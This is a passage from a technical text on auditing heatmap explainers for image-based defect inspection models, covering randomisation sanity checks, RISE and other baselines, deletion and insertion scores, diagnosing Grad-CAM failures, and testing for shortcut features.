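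Replacing a network's weights with random ones destroys what it has learned, so a heatmap that hardly changes can't be explaining what the network learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, produced almost the same heatmaps whatever the weights. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible even though the signs of the heatmap's values were no longer related to those in the original heatmap. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, trace this kind of effect to a step in which some explainers multiply the gradient by the image itself, which adds the image's structure to the heatmap.

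Adebayo and colleagues also describe a version that takes more compute. They train a second network on the same images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compare the two networks' heatmaps. If the heatmaps match, the explainer is insensitive to the relationship between images and labels.

The weight test takes little compute and is now common in audits. Zain and colleagues applied it to their three chest X-ray networks. The correlation between heatmaps before and after randomisation was −0.164 for one network, 0.263 for another and 0.512 for DenseNet-121, which they describe as a marginal failure. Model-agnostic explainers need the test as well, because they can have built-in assumptions about images. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tests one such method by shuffling the weights of four layers in three different ways. Eleven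 of the twelve correlations were between −0.18 and 0.30, but shuffling the fourth layer alone gave 0.92, so an auditor who randomised only that layer would have reached the opposite conclusion.

#### The dispute over the weight test

Later work found that the task can make a heatmap pass or fail this test, regardless of whether the explainer is sound. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so an explainer may correctly highlight it for both a trained and a random network. When they kept the digits but trained a network to detect whether the bottom half was missing, the Guided Backpropagation heatmaps now differed clearly from those of a random network. A scratched bracket on a plain background resembles the digit, so a similar heatmap after randomisation is weak evidence against an explainer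 there.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further objections. One concerns the similarity measure. A common choice is structural similarity, which includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two heatmaps in a small area, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Two heatmaps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the explainer passes with an excellent result. The test therefore favours noisy explainers.

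The other objection is that a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same when later layers are randomised. If a network's early layers don't respond to plain steel, the output of later layers can't depend on it, whether their weights are trained or random, so the steel should be dark in both heatmaps. Binder and colleagues also found that randomising a layer in a ResNet-34 left the network's class scores strongly correlated with the originals, because connections that skip the layer carry the signal past it.

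In their experiment, Guided Backpropagation did worse than three gradient-based methods on the weight test, but substantially better when they replaced patches of the image with a blurred copy and measured the effect on the output. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, offer two corrected versions of the test, one that averages out noise and one that avoids the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the objections and uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic, while *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, calls the test necessary but not sufficient.

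After Binder and colleagues' results, even calling the weight test "necessary" seems too strong, unless the word refers only to heatmaps that don't change at all. In an audit, the test works best as an alarm. If a heatmap is identical after full randomisation, the audit should stop until someone explains why, but a correlation of 0.3 instead of 0.5 is no reason to prefer one explainer to another.

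### Occlusion, LIME and SHAP

The controls so far show whether a heatmap is better than a random ordering. To find out how good it could be, the auditor needs to compare it with a second explainer that works differently, such as a model-agnostic one.

The bracket with two deep scratches shows how three such methods differ. Suppose the classifier's confidence in "reject" is 0.96 when at least one scratch is visible and 0.05 when neither is.

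- Occlusion hides only one patch at a time, and hiding one scratch leaves the other, so the confidence stays at 0.96 and both scratches get a score of zero.
- LIME divides the image into segments of similar colour, hides random combinations of them and fits a linear model to the results. With the left scratch visible, the confidence is always 0.96. With it hidden, the average is (0.96 + 0.05)/2 ≈ 0.51. If all combinations count equally, the left scratch gets a weight of about 0.46, and so does the right one.
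- SHAP uses Shapley values, which average the effect of revealing a segment over all the orders in which the segments could appear. The scratch that appears first raises the confidence by 0.91 and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets about 0.46.

Occlusion is the weakest baseline for parts with several defects, but it is easy to run and explain, and it can be informative on its own. Jia and colleagues show a wafer with a cluster of failures in the centre. DenseNet121's Grad-CAM heatmap highlights the lower left corner, while the occlusion map highlights the centre. This is only one example, but it suggests that the network was sensitive to the cluster and that Grad-CAM missed it.

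LIME and SHAP handle the two scratches correctly, but when they work with segments, the result depends on the segmentation. A hairline crack may share a segment with clean metal, and then the whole segment gets the same score. Exact Shapley values are also impractical to compute for more than a few segments, because each added segment doubles the number of combinations. Software therefore estimates them from a sample of combinations.

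### How RISE works

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, generate each of the method's random masks as follows:

1. Fill a small grid, such as 7 × 7, with ones and zeros, each with a probability of 0.5.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, with smooth transitions between cells.
3. Crop it to the size of the image at a random offset, so that the cell borders fall in different places each time.

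The program multiplies the image by each mask, which darkens the hidden areas to zero, and records the network's confidence. The importance of pixel $\lambda$ is then:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

Here $N$ is the number of masks, $M_i(\lambda)$ is the value of mask $i$ at that pixel, $f(x \odot M_i)$ is the confidence for the masked image and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average mask value, here 0.5. Leaving aside the smooth transitions, *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes $S(\lambda)$ more simply as the network's average output when pixel $\lambda$ is visible. For the bracket with two scratches, this is 0.96 for a scratch pixel. For a pixel of bare metal, one of four equally likely combinations hides both scratches, so the average falls to (3 × 0.96 + 0.05)/4 ≈ 0.73, and both scratches stand out from the metal.

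Petsiuk and colleagues compared four explainers on everyday photographs. The results for their ResNet50 network were:

| Explainer | Model calls per image | Deletion score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1, plus a backward pass | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Occlusion, 64-pixel window moved 8 pixels at a time | about 440 | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 8,000 | 0.108 | 0.727 |

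RISE came first on both scores, but it used eight times as many calls to the network as LIME. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for a second network, VGG16, and Jia and colleagues used the same number on both of their datasets, with an 8 × 8 grid. At 4,000 calls per image, RISE is suited to checking a sample of parts offline rather than producing a heatmap for every part on the line. If even that is too slow, masks based on image segments are an alternative that Andres and colleagues found promising when they had to use fewer masks. Petsiuk and colleagues also show failure cases in which the heatmap contains background noise, partly because the masks are only a sample.

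### Results on the wafer maps

Jia and colleagues scored the native heatmaps, a random order and RISE on 198 wafer maps per network, all with a zero fill.

| Network and native explainer | Deletion: native | Deletion: random | Deletion: RISE | Insertion: native | Insertion: random | Insertion: RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18+CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.531 | 0.492 | 0.858 |
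| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.823 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.448 | 0.453 | 0.823 |
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.689 | 0.480 | 0.818 |

Grad-CAM was no better than random on the two convolutional networks. Its deletion score was 0.012 better than random on ResNet18+CBAM, which is well within the uncertainty for a sample of 198 images, and 0.036 worse on DenseNet121. Swin-Tiny's heatmaps were slightly better than random on deletion and slightly worse on insertion, and only ViT-Tiny's heatmaps were clearly informative.

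RISE scored between 0.091 and 0.130 on all four networks. Jia and colleagues conclude that the differences between the native heatmaps come from the explainers rather than from what the networks have learned. The argument is sound in one respect, because the RISE scores show that each network has a pixel order scoring about 0.1 under this protocol that Grad-CAM didn't find. Without RISE, an auditor might have thought that the convolutional networks spread their evidence too widely for any heatmap to do well. Explaining why Grad-CAM failed belongs to the diagnosis that follows a failed audit.

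The size of RISE's lead is less certain. RISE measures how the output changes when parts of the image are set to zero, and the deletion score also replaces pixels with zeros, so this similarity may inflate RISE's score. Picard and colleagues proved that, for linear models, the best explainer depends on the fill used to replace deleted pixels. Jia and colleagues did not score RISE with a blur fill.

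Petsiuk and colleagues' results on photographs provide some evidence that RISE's lead isn't entirely due to using the same fill for masking and scoring. They measured insertion by restoring pixels to a blurred image, while RISE masked with zeros, and RISE still beat Grad-CAM by 0.05. An auditor can check whether this holds for a particular system by scoring the existing RISE heatmaps with the second fill in the plan. This takes 20 calls per image, instead of the 4,000 needed to generate new heatmaps.

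The ViT-Tiny comparison is also uneven because RISE explains a particular class and Attention Rollout doesn't. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged their Grad-CAM heatmaps over all classes, the deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random order's 0.512. Some of the gap between Attention Rollout's 0.221 and RISE's 0.093 may therefore arise because RISE targets a class, not because it better identifies what the network relies on.

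### Results on MVTec AD

On the MVTec photographs, RISE was much worse than Grad-CAM on deletion. Jia and colleagues ran no random control on this dataset, but the difference between insertion and deletion scores is a partial substitute. When both scores use the same fill, insertion minus deletion averages zero for a random order, so a difference near zero is a sign that a heatmap may be no better than chance. The last two columns below show this difference.

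| Network and native explainer | Deletion: native | Deletion: RISE | Insertion: native | Insertion: RISE | Difference: native | Difference: RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18+CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.846 | 0.905 | 0.433 | 0.019 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.909 | 0.927 | 0.400 | 0.218 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.944 | 0.937 | 0.273 | −0.001 |
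| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.855 | 0.792 | 0.085 | 0.136 |

For ResNet18+CBAM and DenseNet121, the RISE heatmaps look like random orderings, so Grad-CAM's large lead over RISE on these networks is a lead over near-chance results. Grad-CAM still seems informative, since its own differences are far from zero. On ViT-Tiny, RISE scored better than Attention Rollout, but neither did well.

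Jia and colleagues tested whether the masks were too coarse, since each cell of the 8 × 8 grid covers 32 pixels of a 256-pixel image. Finer grids of 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 gave deletion scores of 0.893 and 0.839 on ResNet18+CBAM, and 0.960 and 0.939 on DenseNet121. Swin-Tiny's score worsened from 0.709 to 0.855 and 0.795, and ViT-Tiny's from 0.656 to 0.989 and 0.914. Coarse masks alone evidently don't explain the failure. But the number of masks stayed at 4,000 while the number of cells rose from 64 to as many as 1,024, so the finer heatmaps were probably noisier. Jia and colleagues also tested the finer grids on 50 images instead of 200.

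Jia and colleagues suggest that the pretrained networks differ more in what they have learned than the wafer networks do. The masks could be another cause. A photograph of leather covered in dark blotches looks defective, so the classifier may label nearly every masked image "defective", whether or not the real defect is visible. If the confidence is always about the same, the RISE formula just counts how often each pixel was visible. With 4,000 masks, each pixel is visible about 2,000 times, give or take 32, and the heatmap shows this random variation.

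An auditor can detect the problem from the recorded confidences. If they barely vary between masks, the heatmap is mostly noise. Masks that replace hidden areas with the surface of a defect-free part, instead of darkening them, may solve the problem.

### What the auditor may conclude

The MVTec results show why a model-agnostic baseline needs its own random control. In the table below, one ranking "beats" another only if the difference in their deletion scores exceeds the audit plan's margin for every fill the plan requires.

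| Result | What the auditor may conclude | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The heatmap beats random order and RISE, and RISE beats random order | The heatmap finds pixels that the output depends on, and does so better than direct probing with these masks | Accept this part of the claim for the tested version and fills |
| The heatmap beats random order but not RISE | The ranking is informative, but may miss pixels that RISE finds | Compare the two heatmaps, and use RISE offline for disputed parts |
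| The heatmap beats neither, and RISE beats random order | The heatmap doesn't support the claim, and the explainer is the likely cause because a better ranking exists | Withhold the heatmap and diagnose the failure |
| RISE doesn't beat random order | The comparison with RISE is uninformative, but the heatmap's own result against random order still counts | Check the masks, then try occlusion or another mask fill |

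With a zero fill and a margin of 0.10, ViT-Tiny's wafer heatmaps belong in the second row and those of the other three networks belong in the third. On MVTec AD, ResNet18+CBAM and DenseNet121 probably belong in the fourth row. Grad-CAM may well have passed its own test on both networks, but confirming this would require running the missing random control, which takes about 20 model calls per image.

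## Finding out why a heatmap fails and choosing another method

When a heatmap fails, as Grad-CAM's did on three of the four wafer-map networks, the auditor has to find the cause. The auditor should check for software faults first, because this takes minutes, whereas fixing a mismatch between explainer and network may mean replacing one of them. Most of these checks require access to the network's weights and internal signals.

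### Faults in the software

If the heatmap is blank for every image and every class, the software is probably taking gradients from a layer that can't affect the output. This happens easily with Grad-CAM on a vision transformer. The class token receives information from the patch tokens for the last time in the final block's attention step. Changes to the patch tokens after that step can't affect the class score, so their gradients there are exactly zero, and so are the Grad-CAM weights. MMPretrain's *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization*, a guide to an open-source image-classification toolbox, warns against using the last block's output for this reason, and its example uses the normalisation layer at the start of that block instead. An auditor can detect the fault by checking whether the largest absolute gradient at the chosen layer is zero.

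A poor choice of layer can also produce a heatmap that looks normal. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 explainers on eight networks and measured how much each heatmap changed when they altered the image slightly. Grad-CAM on the transformer ViT-B/16 scored 1.94 with one program and 0.27 with another (lower is more stable). They attribute the difference to the software and the choice of layer.

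The heatmap may also explain the wrong class. MMPretrain's tool explains the predicted class unless the user sets another. A script that always sets the class to "scratch" would produce a scratch heatmap even for a dented part, and that heatmap might look convincing. Storing the class with each heatmap makes this error easy to catch.

Another mistake is to compute gradients from the probability instead of the raw class score. In a two-class network, this multiplies every gradient by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability. When $p$ is 0.9999, the factor is about 0.0001, and low-precision arithmetic may round the gradients to zero.

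For a transformer, the software also has to drop the class token and arrange the remaining tokens in a grid. A mistake here shifts or scrambles the heatmap. To test for it, the auditor can paste the same scratch into several places on a photograph of a good part, confirm that the network rejects each version, and see whether the bright region follows the scratch.

A score clearly worse than random order suggests that the heatmap's ranking is reversed. Samsami and Nassar, in *Faithful but Not Plausible?*, tested explainers on photographs of cracked bridge decks. On a vision transformer, Eigen-CAM's insertion score was 0.439 lower than its deletion score. Eigen-CAM projects the feature maps onto their main direction of variation, and the sign of that direction is arbitrary, so the method can highlight everything except the crack. Samsami and Nassar didn't test this explanation, but one could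 do so by reversing the ranking and scoring it again.

Jia and colleagues checked for several of these faults. They confirmed that the gradients were not zero in the two convolutional networks, that the program used the raw score, and that it explained the predicted class. In a pilot check, removing the ReLU step did not materially change the ranking of the networks. The poor Grad-CAM scores on the convolutional networks therefore need another explanation.

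### Blank, fixed and coarse heatmaps

Grad-CAM can produce a blank heatmap even when the software works correctly. If the weighted sum of the feature maps is negative everywhere, the ReLU step sets every cell to zero. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *GradCam* recommends inspecting the feature maps and the gradients separately, which distinguishes this case from a zero-gradient fault. Grad-CAM++, a variant, can fail because it divides by a quantity that may be close to zero. Nishankar and colleagues got no usable Grad-CAM++ heatmap for 78 of 100 images on the transformer MaxViT-S. When there is no usable heatmap, the display should show that none is available, because stretching a nearly blank one to the full colour range would turn rounding errors into bright regions.

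A heatmap that looks the same for every part is harder to interpret. ResNet18+CBAM produced such heatmaps on the wafer maps, while DenseNet121's bright region moved between corners depending on the class but didn't follow the defect's shape. The average rank correlation between heatmap and failed dies was 0.318 for ViT-Tiny, but 0.042 for Swin-Tiny, 0.037 for ResNet18+CBAM and 0.015 for DenseNet121. These figures measure localisation, so the auditor can't tell from them whether the explainer or the network is at fault. A faithful heatmap of the bracket classifier, for example, would have highlighted the clamp's corner every time. The auditor should cover the highlighted area and run the network again. If its confidence drops, the heatmap may be right and the problem may lie in what the network has learned.

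A heatmap's coarseness depends on its grid. For a 224-pixel image, many networks end in a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each 32 pixels wide. Nishankar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM heatmaps contained square blocks whose edges lined up with these cells. An auditor can divide the image width by the number of cells across the grid to get the cell width, then compare it with the size of the smallest defect.

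Coarse grids may well explain much of the failure on the wafer maps. Swin-Tiny's last grid has only 2 × 2 cells. Standard versions of ResNet18 and DenseNet121 also shrink an image 32-fold, so unless Jia and colleagues changed these designs, their grids had four cells too. A cluster of failures in the centre of the wafer lies partly in all four cells, so it can't be removed first, whatever order the cells are deleted in. The Near-full class fits this explanation. Its failures cover almost the whole wafer, so a fine grid offers little advantage, and it was the only class in which ViT-Tiny didn't have the best deletion score.

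A simple test for coarseness is to compute Grad-CAM one or two stages earlier, where the grid has 4 × 4 or 8 × 8 cells, and score the heatmap again. A large improvement would show that coarseness was the main problem, but the heatmap may not improve, because earlier features are less specific to the class.

### The native-readout hypothesis

Jia and colleagues propose a more general explanation, which they call the native-readout hypothesis. Under a fixed test protocol, they argue, an explainer's distance from the signals the model uses to decide limits how faithful it can be. They judge this distance by directness and by resolution, which is the fineness of the heatmap's grid. They consider Attention Rollout direct because it reads the attention matrices that carry information to the class token, whereas Grad-CAM estimates importance from gradients.

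The hypothesis makes five predictions:

1. Explainers that read the network's own signals score better on deletion and insertion than those that approximate them.
2. The ranking by faithfulness doesn't depend on how well the networks classify.
3. The ranking stays the same when the networks are trained from different seeds.
4. A model-agnostic explainer greatly reduces the differences between networks.
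5. A transformer with spatial feature maps suits Grad-CAM rather than Attention Rollout.

The table shows the wafer-map results with a zero fill. Macro-F1 measures classification performance by combining missed defects and false alarms into a score for each class and averaging those scores. A perfect score is 1.

| Network and explainer | Deletion score | Deletion score, maps all four networks classify correctly | Insertion score | Macro-F1 |
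|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.211 | 0.216 | 0.693 | 0.747 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.452 | 0.480 | 0.792 |
| ResNet18+CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.499 | 0.534 | 0.849 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.554 | 0.511 | 0.853 |

ViT-Tiny's scores agree with the first prediction, and the ranking by deletion score was the same for all three seeds. RISE scored about 0.1 on every network, which matches the fourth prediction.

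The second prediction is less secure. The networks' order by macro-F1 is exactly the reverse of their order by deletion, which is evidence against independence, although four networks are too few to establish a relationship. A weaker classifier might rely on fewer pixels, and its heatmaps would then score well with any explainer. Jia and colleagues think they can rule this out using the 140 maps that all four networks classified correctly. That check removes the effect of errors, but it still compares the same weaker and stronger networks. The RISE scores are a better answer, because they suggest that the other three networks' evidence is about as concentrated as ViT-Tiny's.

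Swin-Tiny is the most informative case because it is a transformer whose output resembles that of a convolutional network. It computes mainly with attention within small windows, merges neighbouring patches from stage to stage, and classifies the image from the average of its last grid. It has no class token, so it lacks the attention row that Attention Rollout uses. Swin-Tiny should behave like ViT-Tiny if the use of attention determines which explainer works, and like the convolutional networks if the form of the final signals does.

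Jia and colleagues conclude that the form of the signals matters, because Swin-Tiny's score of 0.432 is closer to the convolutional networks' scores than to ViT-Tiny's. But Grad-CAM was close to chance on all three networks, so the main thing they share on the wafer maps is that Grad-CAM failed. The MVTec photographs are better evidence, because Grad-CAM seemed informative on all three there.

#### The ablations on ViT-Tiny

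To separate the possible causes, Jia and colleagues applied other explainers to ViT-Tiny. Full rollout, which combines attention from all 12 layers, scored 0.211. The class token's attention in the last layer alone scored 0.367, and Grad-CAM scored 0.492. They attribute the 0.125 difference between Grad-CAM and last-layer attention to directness, and the 0.156 difference between last-layer attention and full rollout to depth. Rollout on ViT-Tiny scored about 0.30 lower than Grad-CAM on the convolutional networks. The difference attributed to directness is 42% of that gap, and the difference attributed to depth is 52%.

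The Grad-CAM result may come from a software fault. Jia and colleagues applied it to the "last Transformer encoder layer", and their example heatmap is blank, which they describe as expected for a network that isn't convolutional. If they used that layer's output, the gradients were exactly zero. A blank heatmap should score about the same as random order, and the scores were 0.492 and 0.480. The gradient checks they report cover only the convolutional networks. They also ran this ablation on a single trained network, while the other two scores are averages over three. Repeating it with Grad-CAM applied at the start of the last block would show whether a fault caused the result. Until then, the ablations support the benefit of combining layers on these wafer maps, but the 42% for directness is doubtful.

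Grad-CAM is also hard to call indirect on a standard ResNet18, which averages its last grid and applies one linear layer. Before the ReLU step, the Grad-CAM sum gives each cell's exact contribution to the class score, apart from a constant and a scale factor. Attention Rollout, by comparison, ignores much of what happens between the attention steps. Grad-CAM's weakness on small images may instead be that each cell of the last grid depends on a large part of the picture, so even an exact score for the cell is weak evidence about individual pixels.

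Jia and colleagues acknowledge that directness and resolution vary together in their networks. They suggest testing a vision transformer with larger patches, or repeating the experiment with 128-pixel wafer maps. Either would show how much of the gap comes from resolution.

### Results on other images and transformers

On the MVTec photographs, the ranking reversed: Grad-CAM on ResNet18+CBAM was the best native heatmap on deletion and Attention Rollout on ViT-Tiny was the worst. Last-layer attention did even worse, at 0.857 against 0.770 for rollout. Jia and colleagues suggest that pretraining on everyday photographs, the type of task and ViT-Tiny's lower accuracy may all have contributed. Resolution could also explain part of the reversal, though it wouldn't explain why rollout did so badly. For a 256-pixel photograph, the last grids of Swin-Tiny and the standard convolutional designs have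 8 × 8 cells instead of 2 × 2, which gives Grad-CAM far more cells with which to separate a defect from its surroundings.

Medical studies offer a more direct test because they apply both types of explainer to the same transformer. In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 on deletion, where lower is better, and plain rollout scored 0.413, but Grad-CAM's lead depended on its use of class information. Last-layer attention scored 0.407, so combining the layers, as rollout does, brought no benefit in that test.

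In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, Barekatain and Glocker (2025) compared Grad-CAM with Gradient Attention Rollout, which uses gradients to make rollout specific to a class. They tested four transformers on breast ultrasound images and photographs of blood cells. ViT, DeiT and DINO all have a class token and differ mainly in size and training, while Swin has a spatial grid. The table gives deletion scores.

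| Network | Blood cells: Grad-CAM | Blood cells: rollout | Ultrasound: Grad-CAM | Ultrasound: rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| DeiT | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| DINO | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Swin | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

Barekatain and Glocker write that Grad-CAM consistently did better, but by these scores each explainer won four of the eight comparisons. The native-readout hypothesis predicts that rollout will do better on the first three networks and Grad-CAM on Swin, which is right only for ViT. The Swin results contradict the fifth prediction, but they are hard to interpret because Swin has no class token and the paper doesn't explain how rollout works without one. Grad-CAM also had the better insertion score on Swin for the ultrasound images.

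Nishankar and colleagues provide a broader test of the fifth prediction, though they measured localisation. On everyday photographs, the share of Grad-CAM's total importance that fell on the object was 0.58 for a convolutional network, 0.51 for Swin-B, which has a spatial grid, and 0.56 for ViT-B/16, which classifies from a class token. The share was only 0.27 for EfficientViT-B2, which has a spatial grid but uses a simplified form of attention, against 0.18 for a random heatmap. Grad-CAM can therefore work on a network that classifies from a class token, and a spatial grid evidently isn't enough to make it work.

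Other comparisons are also mixed:

- In *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), Attention Rollout was the least faithful of four transformer explainers on three sets of photographs. One of its rivals was the paper's own method.
- *TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) reports that rollout was slightly more faithful than Grad-CAM on a hybrid network that outlines foot ulcers. But insertion minus deletion was negative for both (−0.069 and −0.116), so neither may have been better than a random order.
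- Samsami and Nassar found that Grad-CAM++ worked on two convolutional networks but not on a vision transformer, where insertion minus deletion was −0.040. This fits the hypothesis, although a badly chosen layer could produce the same result.
- Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, ranked 11 explainers by six measures. Grad-CAM came first on a vision transformer trained with class labels, and occlusion came first on CLIP, which has the same type of transformer but learned from images paired with text. Structural distance can't explain this difference, since the structure is the same.

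Together, these results don't support using the hypothesis to predict which explainer will score best. It is still useful for drawing up a shortlist, because the engineer has to ask which signals the network uses to classify and whether the explainer is defined for them. The engineer then has to score the shortlisted explainers on the actual network.

### Options after a failure

If the explainer is at fault, changing it usually takes the least work. For a network with a spatial grid, the first methods to try are Grad-CAM at an earlier layer and a finer gradient method. For a transformer with a class token, the first to try are Grad-CAM at the start of the last block and Gradient Attention Rollout. Newer methods, such as FocusViT (Ali, Raza and colleagues, 2026), also combine gradients with attention. FocusViT uses faithfulness to decide how to combine the layers, so the auditor should score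 it with a different fill, as with Ra-NEM.

When several explainers are compared, the best one's lead is partly due to luck. The auditor should therefore compare them on spare images, choose one, and then test it on fresh images against the original pass criteria.

A slower explainer can run offline if nobody needs the heatmap immediately. On one graphics processor, Nishankar and colleagues measured an average of 0.03 seconds per heatmap for Grad-CAM, 0.7 for RISE, 1.5 for LIME and 11 for occlusion. At 0.7 seconds each, RISE heatmaps for 200 rejected parts would take just over two minutes. Larger photographs or more masks would take longer. Score-CAM, which uses the network's feature maps as masks, took between 0.26 and 0.53 seconds in Samsami and Nassar's tests. A slower explainer still has to pass the audit, since even RISE was close to chance on two of the MVTec networks.

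Changing the model makes sense only if the new one still inspects well. Replacing DenseNet121 with ViT-Tiny on the wafer maps would improve the native heatmap's deletion score from 0.525 to 0.211, but the average per-class error rate would double from about 10% to 20%, which few factories would accept. Jia and colleagues suggest developing hybrids that add a small transformer to a convolutional network and use the transformer's attention as the explanation. If the heatmap is too coarse, retraining the existing design with larger images or without its last downsampling step may be enough. Either change produces a new network, which needs its own accuracy test and audit.

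If none of this works, the factory should remove the heatmap. The inspector would then see the photograph, the decision and the confidence, and have to search the whole part for the defect. If that takes too long, the factory can train a separate model to outline defects. It should label the new model's outlines as possible defects, not as explanations of the classifier's decision.

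## Checking whether the model relies on the defect and whether inspectors benefit

Suppose the factory replaces the bracket classifier's explainer, and the new heatmaps pass the faithfulness test by beating a random order with both fills. They correctly highlight the clamp in the corner, because the classifier's decisions depend on it, and for that reason nobody should approve the classifier.

The clamp is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't the defect itself. Researchers often call reliance on shortcuts the Clever Hans effect. Hans was a horse that appeared to understand human language but had learned to read his questioners' faces, and he couldn't answer when he couldn't see them (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a 2026 review, lists background textures, hospital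 identifiers and scanner properties among the shortcuts that image models use. In a factory, the equivalent could be any fixture, lamp or camera that appears more often with defective parts than with good ones.

Overall accuracy can hide a shortcut, but accuracy by source may expose it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from two collections. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every image correctly in one collection, which contained no COVID cases. In the other, its accuracy was 75.2%, and it raised a false alarm for 40% of the images from patients without COVID. The underlying network matched images partly by the text printed on them. A factory can likewise compare error rates by station, provided each station has produced both good and defective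 parts.

### Reviewing the highlighted features

In a feature review, people who know the product examine the heatmaps and name the physical features under the bright areas. Regulatory text for one industry already asks for a review of this kind. Ahangar and colleagues come close to one when they judge their heatmaps against domain knowledge. An audit needs more structure, because an expert who knows that the system rejected a part for a scratch will tend to look for a scratch under the colours. The following procedure hides the decision until the expert has committed to an answer:

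1. Sample about 30 correctly rejected parts of each defect type, every available false reject and missed defect, and some correctly accepted parts. Spread the sample over stations and lots.
2. Shuffle the images and hide the system's decision, class and confidence.
3. Ask two experts, working separately, to outline any defect on the plain photograph.
4. Show them the heatmap and ask what lies under its brightest area. Give them a fixed list of answers, such as the defect, an edge of the part, a fixture, a reflection, the background or nothing recognisable.
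5. Reveal the decisions and count the answers by defect type, outcome and station.
6. If a feature other than the defect keeps recurring, change it in the images and run the network again.

A larger sample lets the review find rarer shortcuts. If a shortcut drives one in ten decisions about dents, the chance that 30 independent dented parts include no example is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. With 20 parts, it is 12%. As in the scoring, parts from the same lot count for less because they are not independent.

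False rejects are often the quickest to interpret, since the bright area may sit on a water droplet or a shadow. Missed defects take an extra step because the system accepted those parts, so its heatmap explains the answer "good". If the explainer can target a class, the auditor should also compute a heatmap for "defective". If that heatmap is faithful and highlights the defect, the network probably responded to the defect too weakly to reject the part, and a different threshold might help. If it highlights something else, the network may need more training images of that defect.

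The last step of the procedure matters because a bright area on the clamp does not prove that the model relies on it. To test this, the engineer can paint the clamp out of images of rejected brackets and paste it into images of good ones from other stations. Kauffmann and colleagues ran a similar test on networks that classify trucks, after finding that one of them, CLIP, used a logo to recognise garbage trucks. They inserted the logo into every test image, so that it no longer helped to separate the classes. CLIP's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, while another network, SimCLR, fell only from 74.8% to 74.5%. When they removed the feature maps that responded most strongly to text, CLIP scored 85.0% even with the logo present.

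The experts' outlines also allow a test of the network that needs no heatmap. A program makes two copies of the image. In the first, it replaces the outlined defect with sound surface, and in the second, it replaces an area of the same size elsewhere on the part. If the network relies on the defect, its confidence in "reject" should fall much further in the first copy than in the second. The bracket classifier's confidence would stay at 0.97 in both. The usual cautions about fills apply, and if a part has two defects, both need to be replaced.

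### How better image resizing led to missed defects

An expert can name a clamp or a reflection, but some shortcuts don't correspond to any object in the picture. Kauffmann and colleagues found one in anomaly detectors. Their main example, D2Neighbors, shrinks each photograph to 224 × 224 pixels and compares it with its training images of good parts by squared distance:

$$d(x,u) = \sum_i (x_i - u_i)^2$$

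Here $x_i$ and $u_i$ are the values of pixel $i$ in the new image and in a training image. The anomaly score is roughly the smallest of these distances. On five MVTec AD categories (bottle, capsule, pill, toothbrush and wood), this simple method missed only 4% of the defects. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, was 0.92.

The model's heatmaps fell largely on the real defects, so the model might well have passed a feature review. But a noticeable part of the anomaly score came from the background. Kauffmann and colleagues split the explanation by spatial frequency, which separates broad shapes from fine variation between neighbouring pixels, and found that most of the background's contribution came from the fine variation.

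They then changed the software that shrinks the photographs. The original method keeps only one pixel from each small block. The replacement uses antialiasing, which smooths the transitions between neighbouring pixels and gives a better image. With the replacement, missed defects rose from 4% to 26%, and the F1 score fell to 0.80.

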